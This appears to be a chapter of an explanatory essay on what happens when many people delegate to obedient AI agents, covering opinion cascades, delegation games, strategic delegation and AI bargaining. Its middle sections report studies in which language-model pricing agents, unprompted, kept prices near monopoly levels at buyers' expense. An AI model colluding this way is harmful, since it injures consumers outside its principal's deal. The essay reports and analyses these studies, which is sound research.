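The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h measures its bias, with a positive h favouring A. Take β = 2 and h = 0.2 as an example. An agent that sees an evenly divided group chooses A 69 per cent of the time. If everybody else supports B, it chooses A only 4 per cent of the time. So a group that starts out unanimous for B stays about 94 per cent for B, although every member favours A when the others are evenly split. A group can get stuck like this if β is greater than 1 and the bias is smaller than

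> √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

which is about 0.27 when β = 2.

By this criterion, groups could get stuck on the opinion they were biased against in more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for Gemini and about 30 per cent for ChatGPT. De Marzo and colleagues tested the prediction on 20 random pairs for each model, with ten runs that each began with a large majority for the opinion the agents were biased against. The formula distinguished the groups that stayed there from those that recovered. Gemma agents always moved to renewable energy rather than fossil fuels, whatever the starting split. They moved to "gender self-identification" rather than "biological sex classification" from an even split, but almost always to the latter if nine in ten agents supported it at the beginning. Larger models tended to follow the majority more closely than smaller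 ones of the same family.

The Gemini and ChatGPT models were small versions that did little or no reasoning before answering, and the opinions were labels without arguments. Every agent saw every other agent, which is rare outside a laboratory. The wording of the prompt could also move a topic into or out of the range in which groups get stuck. Most importantly, an experimenter had started the groups that got stuck with a large majority on the wrong side.

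The two studies are more compatible than they may seem. Flint and colleagues start every agent with an empty memory, and a large group then reaches the same outcome each time. De Marzo and colleagues vary the starting point, and the outcome varies with it. No agent disobeyed in either study. Flint's agents were told to earn points and did, while De Marzo's could pick either opinion.

This also limits what we can learn from the experiments about obedient agents. None of the agents had a principal who cared which word or opinion won, and an agent with firm orders to say B would have kept saying B. De Marzo and colleagues included some agents that never changed their opinion, and found that enough of them could permanently shift a group's opinion. The results therefore concern choices that principals leave to their agents' judgement, which in practice is most choices. If a thousand people tell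 their agents to pick a sensible standard contract, and the agents watch what other agents pick, they may settle on one that few of the people, or of the agents if asked alone, would have chosen.

### Whether AI also insulates people from each other

Delegation could also loosen the coupling between people's outcomes. An agent can write a small firm its own booking program, which will not go down whenever everyone else's does. It can read five hundred letters from other agents and pass on the three that matter, or find another supplier within a minute when the usual one fails. If such measures cut the effect of each other agent from 0.001 to 0.0001, then 10,000 agents pushing the same way would move a principal's outcome by 1 rather than 10, which is no more than her own agent moves it.

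The engineering literature gives this view some support. Dulac and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately decoupled it. The designers divided the sky into sectors that barely interact, with strict rules for handing aircraft from one to the next. Ample distance between aircraft leaves time to correct a controller's mistake. Designers usually choose tight coupling because it is more efficient, but Dulac and colleagues think looser designs can usually achieve the same basic goals.

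However, an authority divided the sky for everybody. Pilots who each claimed as much empty air as they felt they needed might well leave too little for the rest. The second laundry slot also insulated a household against an awkward week, but it took slack from the neighbours, whereas a washing machine of one's own takes nothing from them.

AI will provide insulation of both sorts. It seems more likely to provide the harmless sort where software can make more of what people need, such as booking programs, translations or advice. Land, housing and jobs are different because agents can do little except compete for what exists. For example, an agent that reads five thousand letters for a landlord with one flat to let doesn't add to the supply of flats.

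## Side effects and strategic dependence between obedient agents

Each extra letter the flat-hunters' agents send makes other people slightly worse off. A simple case shows how large the combined losses can be.

Suppose a hundred principals use the same online booking service, and each has an agent that can check it every second instead of every hour. Constant checking brings the agent's principal 1, because she gets her answers sooner, but it slows the service down and costs each of the other 99 people 0.05. Checking constantly pays her 1 more than not doing so, whatever the others do, so an obedient agent that serves only her will do it. All hundred agents do the same, and each principal ends at

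> 1 − 99 × 0.05 = −3.95

If none of them had checked constantly, everybody would be at 0. A principal who sees the damage and tells her agent to stop loses 1 and improves each of the others' results by only 0.05. If fifty principals did this, they would end at −2.5 and the fifty who carried on would end at −1.45.

The result depends on how many people use the service. If ten users all check constantly, each has a net gain of 0.55, so a trial of that size would make the agents look harmless. With 21 users the gains and losses cancel, and with more than that everyone would be better off without the feature.

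### Two cars on the same road

In this example, each principal can pick her best instruction without knowing what the others are doing. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) offers a framework that also covers cases where she can't. In a *delegation game*, each principal delegates to one agent, and only the agents act. Agents and principals have separate payoffs, because an agent may not want what its principal wants.

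In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between the Autobahn and a beach road. The Autobahn is worth 6 and the beach road 2, but if both cars take the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the Autobahn or 2 on the beach road. The table gives one car's payoff, which we can also take to be its passenger's.

| | Other car takes the Autobahn | Other car takes the beach road |
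|---|---|---|
| This car takes the Autobahn | 3 | 6 |
| This car takes the beach road | 2 | 0 |

The Autobahn is better in both columns, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both cars to take it, and the passengers average 3. If the cars split up, the passenger on the Autobahn gets 6 and the one on the beach gets 2, which averages 4. Neither will volunteer for the beach, since 2 is less than 3, but if they took turns, each would average 4.

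Suppose congestion is worse, so that sharing the Autobahn lowers each passenger's payoff by 5 instead of 3, to only 1. Then each car should take the road the other does not. Either way of splitting up is now an equilibrium with an average payoff of 4, but each passenger would prefer to be the one on the Autobahn. Cars that cannot communicate may settle into a third equilibrium, in which each takes the Autobahn with probability 6/7 and the average payoff is about 1.7.

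### Four measures of what can go wrong

Sourbut and colleagues separate problems of control, between a principal and her agent, from problems of cooperation, between the agents. Each kind can come from clashing preferences or from a lack of competence, so they use four measures, each from 0 to 1.

*Individual alignment* measures how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's. Sourbut and colleagues first put both sets of payoffs on a standard scale, because doubling all of someone's payoffs does not change what she prefers, and then measure the distance between them. The score is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones.

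*Individual capability* is the share of the available payoff that an agent gets, given what the others do. If the other car is on the beach road, this car can get from 0 to 6. A car that picks its road by tossing a coin averages 3, so its individual capability is 0.5.

*Collective alignment* measures how close the agents' preferences are to those of an imaginary agent that cares about everyone's average payoff. It equals 1 only if all the agents have the same preferences. With the distance measure Sourbut and colleagues use in their experiments, the two cars in the table score about 0.35.

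For agents that make no mistakes, *collective capability* is the fraction of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best outcome that they close. The two cars score 0 if they average 3, and 1 if they average 4. The score doesn't depend on whether they close the gap by a rule, a habit or a bargain.

This last measure grew out of the *price of anarchy*, which the computer scientists Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1999. The price of anarchy compares the best possible total with the total in the worst Nash equilibrium, usually as a ratio. The ratio is 4/3 both for the cars in the table and for the households with one washing machine. When sharing the Autobahn costs 5, the ratio is 7/3.

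Strategic dependence sometimes does only limited harm. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that if the delay on every road increases linearly with traffic, drivers who each choose their own fastest route spend at most a third more time in total than perfectly coordinated drivers. In other games, the loss has no such limit.

### Perfect agents, large losses

Sourbut and colleagues prove that principals can lose almost everything even when every agent shares its principal's preferences exactly and makes no mistakes. Their proof uses the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. Suppose two principals get 0.99 each if both agents cooperate and 0.01 each if neither does. If only one agent cooperates, its principal gets 0 and the other gets 1. Both agents therefore refuse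 to cooperate, and each principal gets 0.01 instead of 0.99, a loss of 98 per cent of the range of possible payoffs. By choosing other numbers, we can bring the loss as close to 100 per cent as we like.

A second proof uses the Traveller's Dilemma to show that the problem can persist even when people want nearly the same thing. In the usual version, an airline has lost two travellers' identical suitcases, and each traveller claims a whole number of pounds between 2 and 100. The airline pays both the lower claim, adding 2 for whoever made it and deducting 2 from the other. If both claim 100, both get 100. But claiming 99 when the other claims 100 earns 101, so each agent undercuts the other until both claim 2, the only equilibrium.

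The two travellers' payoffs never differ by more than 4, and their collective alignment is above 0.9, compared with 0.35 for the cars. Yet the travellers lose about 97 per cent of the range, while the cars lose a sixth. As the number of possible claims grows, both collective alignment and the share of the range lost approach 1. Human players may well be too sensible to claim 2. If so, agents that reason exactly would leave them worse off.

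There is also an upper limit on what the principals can lose. Let V be the principals' average payoff and Vmax the highest average that the agents' actions could give them, and let v and vmax be the same for the agents' own payoffs. Sourbut and colleagues prove that

> Vmax − V ≤ (4K/n) Σ mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + λ[(v₀ − vₑ) + (1 − CC)(vmax − v₀)] + R

- The sum at the start is the loss from disloyal agents. IAᵢ is the individual alignment of agent i, and a shortfall counts for more if principal i has more at stake, which mᵢ measures. K is a constant that depends on how we measure the distance between preferences, and n is the number of principals.
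- The difference v₀ − vₑ is the loss from agents' mistakes. v₀ is the agents' average in the worst equilibrium if they never slip, and vₑ is the average in the worst one if they slip as much as their individual capabilities allow.
- CC is collective capability, so (1 − CC)(vmax − v₀) is the part of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best outcome that the agents fail to close.
- λ converts the agents' payoffs into the principals' units. R is a remainder that can appear when some agents' payoffs are on a larger scale than others', relative to those of their principals.

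If all the agents are loyal, make no mistakes and have the same payoffs as their principals, the terms for disloyalty and mistakes are zero, as is R, and λ is 1. The limit is then (1 − CC)(Vmax − V₀), where V₀ is the principals' average in the worst equilibrium. If the two cars do not cooperate at all, the limit is 1, which is exactly what they lose. So the argument from obedient AI addresses losses from disloyalty and mistakes, but not losses from agents failing to cooperate.

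Nearly faultless agents may do even worse. For any error rate, however low, Sourbut and colleagues construct a game in which perfect agents give everyone the best possible result but agents with that error rate can end up with almost nothing.

If the agents are perfect on both individual measures and on collective capability, the outcome is Pareto efficient for the principals, but it may not give them the highest average payoff. Say Ann values a concert ticket at 10 and Ben values it at 6. Their agents cooperate to maximise the sum of their own payoffs. Ann's agent has the same payoffs as Ann, but Ben's agent has payoffs three times as large as Ben's. Ben's agent still has Ben's preferences, since multiplying by three changes no ranking. The agents give the ticket to Ben, because 18 is more than 10, and the two people average 3 instead of 5. The result is efficient because giving Ann the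 ticket would make Ben worse off. Sourbut and colleagues show that perfect agents maximise the principals' average if the ratio of an agent's payoffs to its principal's is the same for every agent. The principals' preferences alone don't determine those ratios, so somebody has to set them.

Sourbut and colleagues also tested the measures on randomly generated games. They held three of the four measures at 0.9, varied the fourth, and drew 25 games with about ten outcomes each at every value. The principals' average payoff rose with each measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attributed to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. The general pattern held in games with up to about a thousand outcomes, though the theoretical limits were looser in the larger games.

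Random games are a mild test, though. If each player's ranking of the four outcomes in a two-by-two game is random, only one game in 144 is a prisoner's dilemma. People competing for the same customers, flats or road space face prisoner's dilemmas much more often.

### When prices make selfish agents efficient

Selfish choices can lead to an efficient result in certain markets. The *first welfare theorem*, which Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved in its modern form in 1951, applies to markets where everything people care about has a price, nobody is big enough to influence prices, and everyone could always use a little more of something. If each person, or each person's obedient agent, buys the best bundle that person can afford, the result is Pareto efficient.

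Suppose some other way of dividing up the same goods made Ann better off and nobody worse off. Ann's new bundle must cost more than she had to spend, or she would have bought it. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as they had to spend, for a similar reason. Together, the new bundles would therefore cost more than the total people had to spend, which is the value of all the goods. That is impossible, because they contain the same goods at the same prices.

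The theorem doesn't cover the hundred users of the booking service because slowing the service has no price. Suppose the operator charged 4.95 for constant checking and gave 0.05 to each of the other users. A user who gained only 1 from constant checking would have their agent stop. A user who gained 6 would continue, keep 1.05 after paying, and leave nobody worse off. But someone would have to calculate the charge and be able to collect it.

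An efficient economy can still leave most people with little control over it. If one person owns everything, that is Pareto efficient, because any change would take something from her. The theorem holds for whatever people own at the start, and a market responds to their wishes roughly in proportion to what they can spend. If a person with no money changes her mind about what she wants, this has no effect on what shops stock. If AI takes over most paid work and wages collapse, the theorem will still apply, although most people will have lost most of their influence over what the economy produces.

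Economists would answer that a society can redistribute wealth first and then let the market work. In theory, under somewhat stronger assumptions, it can reach any efficient outcome this way. But no principal's agent can decide alone to redistribute.

### Instructing an agent to want something else

The theorem also fails when there are only a few sellers, because each seller's choices move the price. In that case a principal may not want her agent to pursue her interests. Thomas Schelling noted in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by sending an agent whose instructions cannot be changed. John Vickers (1985) and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987) applied this idea, which economists call *strategic delegation*, to firms and found that owners can earn more profit by telling their managers to aim for something other than profit.

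Suppose two sellers offer the same product through agents. Each unit costs 10 to make, and the price is 40 minus the total number of units sold. If both agents maximise profit, each sells 10 units at a price of 20 and earns its seller 100. If one seller instead tells her agent to act as if each unit sold earned an extra 6, her agent sells 14 units, the rival's agent does best by cutting back to 8, and the price falls to 18. She then earns 112, and her rival earns 64.

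| | Rival's agent pursues profit | Rival's agent counts 6 extra per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Her agent pursues profit | 100 | 64 |
| Her agent counts 6 extra per unit | 112 | 72 |

The figures are her true profit. She earns more with the distorted instruction in both columns, and so does her rival, so both give it and each earns 72. This is a prisoner's dilemma between the sellers over what to tell their agents. Buyers benefit because the price falls to 16. But Fershtman and Judd found that when sellers with slightly different products choose prices rather than quantities, they want their agents to sell less aggressively, and prices rise.

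Strategic delegation makes it less clear what obedience means. The owner deliberately chooses an agent whose preferences differ from her own. The agent does exactly what she told it to do, so her individual control is complete, but because of that difference its individual alignment, as Sourbut and colleagues define it, is below 1. Their model leaves out this kind of delegation.

The instruction works only if the rival knows about it and believes it will last. If the rival has already cut back to 8 units, the owner would do best to quietly switch her agent back to maximizing profit. It would then sell 11 units and earn her 121 instead of 112. AI could make the instruction more or less believable. An owner can publish an AI agent's exact instructions, but can't easily prove what a human manager has been told. However, if the agent accepts new instructions at any moment, publishing the current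 ones doesn't commit the owner to keeping them.

### Sellers' agents that keep prices high

In most of these examples the agents' failure to cooperate hurts their own principals, but cooperation between agents can also hurt other people. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort failures into three kinds. *Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate between agents that have the same goal, as with the two technicians who failed to turn their keys together. *Conflict* is a failure to cooperate between agents with different goals, such as the two cars. *Collusion* is cooperation where we do not want it, and markets are the main example. Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that make such failures more likely, including private information, difficulty making credible promises, and feedback between systems that adapt to each other. They state that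 aligning each agent with its own principal will not prevent conflict if the principals' interests diverge.

Whether cooperation between agents is good depends on whose payoffs we count. If the only principals in a delegation game are the sellers, agents that keep prices high have high collective capability. If we also count the buyers as principals, the same behaviour lowers the average payoff.

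Language models do this without anyone asking them to. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave each of two sellers an agent and told it, in everyday language, to maximise long-term profit. The instructions did not hint at cooperation, and the agents could communicate only through the prices they set. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. A later version of the paper reports the same result with GPT-5.2.

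Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices and profits. When the instructions repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, profits came close to monopoly levels. When they mentioned selling more by charging less, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues traced the high prices partly to the agents' notes about price wars. When they reset the simulation to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with notes from other runs that advised against price wars, the agents charged considerably more.

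Two sellers with the same model is a special case, so Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in one market and used cheap models from four companies. Lee told each agent to maximise its firm's profit and let it look up the last 20 rounds of prices and its own sales and profits. Each unit costs 1 to supply. The competitive price, at which no seller gains by changing its own price in a single round, is 1.33, and a monopolist who owned all four firms would charge 2.05. Lee ran every mix of models 20 times for 200 rounds and measured the last 50 rounds. In the table, 0 per cent of the extra profit is what sellers earn at the competitive price, and 100 per cent is what a monopolist would earn.

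| Agents in the market | Average price | Share of the extra monopoly profit | Buyers' benefit (0 = monopoly, 1 = competition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 0.21 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | −0.19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 0.76 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | −0.11 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | −0.01 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 0.94 |

The Claude markets are the clearest case of obedient agents serving their sellers at the buyers' expense. The agents settled on a single price within 10 to 15 rounds and kept it. In the GPT markets, both buyers and sellers lost because prices drifted above the monopoly level and customers left, which is better described as incompetence than as collusion. In four of the 20 Gemini runs, all the agents stayed at their opening price of 3.00, and each seller earned less than half of the competitive profit. In their notes, the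 agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

Mixing models in a market made no significant difference to collusion on average, and only the market with one agent of each model was clearly less collusive than the single-model markets. The sellers that kept prices up did not profit most. When two Gemini agents faced two DeepSeek agents, the Gemini agents charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek agents 1.79, but the DeepSeek agents earned more because they took more customers. Lee used only the cheapest version of each model and one set of instructions, so the ranking of the models may not last.

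Collusion of this kind depends on the sellers' patience. In Lee's market, each of the four sellers earns 0.20 a round if all charge 2.05. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 earns 0.34 in that round, but only 0.08 in each later round if the others then drop to the competitive price for good. The cut is unprofitable if the seller values next round's profit at more than about 54 per cent of the same profit now. An agent told to maximise long-run profit will easily meet that condition, so obeying its instruction may well mean keeping the price high. The model in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), however, allows sellers to differ in patience. High prices are then harder to sustain, because the least patient agent has the most to gain from a cut.

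How a seller connects an agent to the market can matter as much as which model the seller uses. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market in which every buyer goes to the cheapest seller, which ought to drive prices down nearly to cost. Most of the ordinary learning programs they tested did bring prices down that far. Language-model agents that set a price every round and saw a full record of their rival's prices kept prices so high that buyers got only 15 per cent of the total gain from trade. When the agents received summaries of their own results and updated their pricing only every 25 or 50 rounds, buyers got 95 per cent. In a related market with less extreme competition, hiding the rival's price or summarising the history each roughly halved the amount by which prices exceeded the competitive level.

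Sellers have reason to adopt even the agents that are better for buyers, which work from summaries. Against four ordinary learning programs, these agents took 71 to 72 per cent of the profit over 2,000 rounds by undercutting. But a seller who sees that the other set-up earns more when a rival uses it too will be tempted to switch. Bichler and colleagues also paired differently connected agents. In one run, one agent held the highest permitted price, while the other matched it two thirds of the time, charged slightly less in the rest, and earned 66 per cent of the profit. These were single runs, so they only illustrate what may happen.

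This is a problem for competition law, which generally requires an agreement between the sellers. The sellers in these experiments had no agreement, and a regulator who read the instructions in Lee's market would find little except a request for profit. Bichler and colleagues therefore want regulators to look at the whole system and at the path of actual prices. Fish and colleagues quote a US Justice Department official, Daniel Glad, as saying in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance," so the department does not seem inclined to accept the agents' independence as an excuse.

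## Agents that negotiate for their principals

When Sunday work costs each baker 4, both would gain from a contract to stay closed, since each now ends the week at −2 instead of 0. But one of them would have to propose the contract, and both would have to agree on exceptions, write it down and check that the other shop is really shut. If that costs each baker more than 2, they are right not to bother. Their agents set the opening hours exactly as instructed, but nobody asked the agents to talk to each other. Agents that could also negotiate might get both bakers what they want, and some people hope the same is true of society at large. Their argument has three premises:

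1. People go on harming each other, in ways they would pay to stop, because agreements cost too much to reach.
2. AI agents can reach agreements at almost no cost.
3. Loyal agents will make the agreements that benefit their principals.

Therefore, agents that are loyal only to their own principals will give those principals joint control.

The first premise goes back to the economist Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). Suppose a carpenter earns 30 a week by sawing in the evenings, and quiet evenings are worth 50 to the translator next door. If the law lets him saw, she can pay him 40 to stop, and both are better off. If the law entitles her to quiet, he would have to pay her at least 50 for permission, which is more than he earns by sawing, so the evenings are quiet either way. Now suppose that reaching an agreement costs 25 in time, awkwardness and legal advice. The two would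 gain only 20 from the deal, so if the law lets the carpenter saw, he keeps sawing.

Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, argues for the second premise in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He imagines that everyone has an AI advocate that knows its principal's wishes in detail, for example that loud music is fine on a Saturday but not on a Sunday. The advocate for a family whose child has asthma could set a price for diesel lorries to enter their street, and each lorry's agent would decide whether to pay or take another route. When a neighbour in labour has to get to hospital, all the advocates would drop their prices at once. Ten thousand residents could instantly form a coalition and set a joint price for a factory's extra smoke. Krier thinks bargaining that now costs $10,000 in legal fees might cost pennies. He still wants a state to enforce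 the contracts and to forbid what nobody should be able to buy, such as the release of a pathogen.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues are more guarded in *The Coasean Singularity?*. They agree that agents could easily find prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and check that the other side keeps them. An agent could also haggle with many landlords at once and start on a summer rental eighteen months ahead. But easier bargaining also means more of it, and tailored job applications that take no effort to write could swamp employers as the flat-hunters' letters swamped landlords. The effort of applying also used to show that the applicant wanted that particular job. They expect platforms to respond with fees and limits, which would deliberately make applying and bargaining somewhat harder again. They leave open whether people will be better off overall.

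They also give a reason to doubt the third premise. Some people will bring their own agent to a market, but others will use one that the platform lends them, which the platform may design to steer them towards its own products. We can set this problem of disloyalty aside here, because the conclusion does not follow even if every agent is perfectly loyal and bargaining takes no time, effort or money.

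### Deals that private information prevents

In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that two people may fail to make a worthwhile deal even if bargaining costs nothing. Suppose a seller's cost and a buyer's value are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each person knows only her own number. They should trade whenever the value exceeds the cost, which happens half the time. If they traded in exactly those cases, the average gain over all pairs would be 1/6, counting pairs that don't trade as zero.

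A buyer who would pay 0.8 does better by saying 0.6. We could remove her reason to lie by charging her the seller's stated cost and paying the seller her stated value. Each side's statement then affects whether they trade but not the price that side faces, so neither gains by lying. But if the value is 0.8 and the cost is 0.3, the buyer pays 0.3, the seller receives 0.8, and an outsider has to supply the missing 0.5. Each side gets the whole gain from the trade, so the outsider has to add an amount equal to that gain, which is 1/6 on average. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that any arrangement needs at least this large an average subsidy if it makes every worthwhile trade and leaves both sides free to stay out.

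Without a subsidy, the best possible arrangement makes a trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4. If d is the difference between value and cost, the average gain is

> ∫ d(1 − d) dd, from d = 1/4 to d = 1, which is 9/64

The same integral from 0 gives the total possible gain, 1/6, so this arrangement achieves about 84 per cent of it. It misses 44 per cent of the worthwhile deals, but those are the ones with the smallest gains. One way to reach this result is for both parties to name a price in secret and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In the standard equilibrium, a buyer with value v offers 2v/3 + 1/12 and a seller with cost c asks for 2c/3 + 1/4. If the value is 0.6 and the cost is 0.5, the buyer offers 0.48 and the seller asks for 0.58, so they don't trade, even though the deal would have been worth 0.1.

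Loyal agents would also hide their principals' true limits, because an agent that revealed its principal's limit would get her a worse price. Faster or cheaper talks would not remove this obstacle, since each side would still have reason to hide its limit.

AI agents could also reduce losses by searching widely, because the loss shrinks quickly as more people buy and sell the same thing. That does little for the translator, who has only one carpenter next door. The theorem also assumes that the parties can't be sure a trade would benefit them both. If both know that the buyer's value is above 0.7 and the seller's cost is below 0.3, they can trade at 0.5. Agents that learn a lot about the other side may therefore make some deals possible that would otherwise fail. But Shahidi and colleagues note that a firm can charge a customer more if it knows she would pay more, so they expect consumers'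 agents to withhold information.

### Deals among many people

The problem gets worse as the group grows. Suppose the residents of a building are considering a roof garden that costs 0.4 per resident, and each resident privately values it at somewhere between 0 and 1. The average value is 0.5, so in a large building the garden is almost certainly worth having. Under the simplest scheme, the residents build the garden only if everyone agrees to pay 0.4. Each resident agrees with probability 0.6, so a building with two residents gets the garden 36 per cent of the time, and a building with ten gets it 0.6 per cent of the time.

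If a scheme charges keen residents more, a keen resident can pretend to be lukewarm. In a large group, her answer hardly affects whether the garden gets built, so answering honestly only raises what she pays. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1990 that the chance of any scheme succeeding falls towards zero as the group grows, if everyone is free to refuse.

Krier anticipates that a few people will hold out for absurd sums. When a developer wants to build in a neighbourhood, Krier proposes that the homeowners join a bargaining club. Each owner privately enters the lowest payment she would accept, and software turns these figures into one offer to the developer at a common price. Krier thinks owners would have no reason to exaggerate, because an inflated figure risks the deal without raising the owner's own payment. That isn't quite right if every owner has to accept the price.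 Suppose three owners would accept 10, 20 and 60, and the developer would pay up to 300 in total. The common price has to be 60. If the third owner claims 90 instead, the total is 270, the deal still goes through, and she gets 90. Whoever sets the price can gain by exaggerating, and nobody knows in advance who that will be.

His other remedy is a fee on high claims. An owner who says her consent is worth 10 million would pay, for example, 1 per cent of that every year. This could work, but only because she can't opt out. Mailath and Postlewaite's result depends on everyone being free to refuse, and a compulsory fee, like a majority vote or a compulsory purchase, removes part of that freedom. Agents could make such rules much easier to run, though the group would still need some way to impose them on members who object.

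Bargaining among several parties can also fail when nobody has secrets. In 1981 Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen described two factories whose smoke harms a laundry. The table shows what the three businesses can earn alone or together.

| Who works together | Joint earnings |
|---|---|
| Small factory alone | 3 |
| Large factory alone | 8 |
| Laundry alone | 24 |
| Both factories | 15 |
| Small factory and laundry | 31 |
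| Large factory and laundry | 36 |
| All three | 40 |

The three parties earn the most, 40 in total, when they all work together. But for their agreement to last, each pair must get at least what it could earn without the third party. Those amounts are 15, 31 and 36, which add up to 82. Adding up the pairs counts each party's share twice, so the three would need at least 41 in total. They have only 40, so no agreement among all three can last.

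Suppose they agree on 6 for the small factory, 10 for the large one and 24 for the laundry. The large factory and the laundry can leave and take 11 and 25. That leaves the small factory with 3, so it offers the laundry 26 and keeps 5. The large factory, now left with 8, offers the small one 6 and keeps 9. The laundry is back at 24, so it returns to the large factory, and they again take 11 and 25. Agents that don't tire could keep repeating this cycle.

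A binding contract would stop them. If the large factory and the laundry commit to each other, the three parties have 39 in total, and bringing in the small factory raises that to 40. But whoever signs first gets the better share.

### Programs that read each other

The ability to make binding commitments may be the most important thing that AI agents add. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) studies players who, instead of choosing an action, each submit a computer program that can read the other's program before it acts. Each baker could submit this one:

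> If the other program is word for word the same as this one, stay closed on Sunday. Otherwise, open.

If both bakers submit this program, both shops stay closed and each baker gets 0. If one submits anything else, the other's shop opens and she gets at most −2. So neither gains by changing her program, even if they deal with each other only once and no court would enforce a contract.

Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any result that gives each party at least what it could guarantee itself alone. Bad results also remain possible. If both programs simply output "open", neither baker gains by changing hers, so the bakers still have to coordinate on the better pair. Sellers could also use such programs to keep prices high. The sellers in Lee's simulated market had to care enough about future profit to resist cutting prices, but programs that read each other could hold a monopoly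 price in a single round. The bakers' customers, who might like fresh bread on Sundays, also have no program in the exchange.

Real AI agents are harder to read than a two-line program. A test for identical wording fails if two programs differ by a single comma, so later researchers designed programs that try to work out what the other program will do. A large language model has billions of parameters, and nobody can yet reliably predict its behaviour by inspecting them. An agent's owner would also have to prove that the program she shows is the one that will act. Private information remains a problem too, because a program may show how an agent will behave without showing what its principal wants, and if a buyer's program contained the most she would pay, showing it would reveal that limit.

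Agents can still share some information safely. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of a job applicant who wants to know about maternity leave but fears that asking will count against her. If both sides commit their agents in advance to asking every legally permitted question, a question about maternity leave no longer reveals anything about her.

### Experiments with negotiating agents

Current agents are good at closing deals between two parties. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract. The seller makes a product for 30 a unit and the buyer resells it at 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high (around 80 units) or low (around 40). The agents take turns proposing a quantity and a payment for up to ten rounds. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played both roles.

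The agents reached agreement 98.9 per cent of the time and achieved 95.4 per cent of the maximum joint profit. This is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite, because both sides knew from the start that a profitable deal existed. The agents took about three rounds on average, while perfectly rational bargainers would have needed 1.25. After applying the discount for delay stated in the agents' instructions, the joint profit falls to about two thirds of the maximum. Liang and Xu treat that figure as a stress test, since a round between AI agents takes only seconds. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for their own side in 19.2 per cent of cases, while the strongest group never did.

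How the agents divided the profit depended most on the level of patience the instructions assigned to each side, and much less on how capable the agents were. Because the principal writes her agent's instructions, she can tell it to bargain as if she were more patient than she is, which is another case of strategic delegation. If both principals do this, they may just prolong the talks, which took longest, at 3.39 rounds, when both agents were instructed to be patient.

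Agents have more trouble when three parties bargain and people decide whether to use them. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) put 243 people into groups of three to trade coloured chips that had a different, private value for each player. On each turn, one player proposed a swap and the other two accepted or declined. Every group played three nine-turn games, with a different kind of optional AI help in each game. An advisor suggested a move, a coach commented on the player's own idea, and a delegate moved for the player, who could not veto the move. All three kinds of help used the same model.

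In an earlier study, groups without AI had achieved 53.7 per cent of the best possible total. Access to the delegate raised this by 8.4 percentage points, the coach by 2.6 and the advisor by 0.6. Only the delegate's effect was statistically significant (p = 0.033), and it was no longer significant after correction for the three comparisons (p = 0.10). So free expert bargaining brought the groups to about 62 per cent at most. Some of the remaining gap may be impossible for any bargainers to close, because the best possible total assumes that everyone's values are public.

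Players often overruled their advisors and coaches. They changed 29 per cent of the offers that the advisor drafted, more often to make the trade smaller than to make it larger. When the coach disagreed with a player's decision to accept or decline an offer, the player nearly always kept to the decision. Using an advisor or coach also took about ten of the sixty seconds in a turn, which left players little time to think. The delegate was the only form of help that seemed to improve the group's result, and it gave players the least say over their own moves. Yet when the researchers asked players which kind of help they would want next time, only 19 per cent chose the delegate, while 44 per cent chose the advisor.

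### Representatives of unequal strength

Jan Kulveit, who worked on the idea of gradual disempowerment, doubts that giving every person a loyal AI representative would prevent it. Companies and governments would have representatives too, he argues, and could afford stronger ones. An ordinary person who sues a large company today faces a better legal team, but she may still outwit it because both sides think with human brains. If her side runs on a cheap model and the company's runs on the best model with as much computing time as it wants, he expects her to lose. A company can also design its agents to share information and act together, while its customers' agents each serve a different principal. Kulveit concludes that such representatives would help somewhat, but that people also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens.

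Several experiments support his worry about unequal bargains. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over electronics, vehicles and property with real retail prices. They compared three weaker models with the stronger DeepSeek-R1. When negotiating against DeepSeek-R1, the weaker models paid 1 to 2 per cent more as buyers than DeepSeek-R1 did in the same role, and received 7 to 14 per cent less as sellers. Buyers' agents with large budgets also haggled less, and some paid more than the list price after revealing their budget. Newer models would avoid many of these mistakes, but the weaker models' disadvantage came from the gap between the two sides, so it could persist if both improve.

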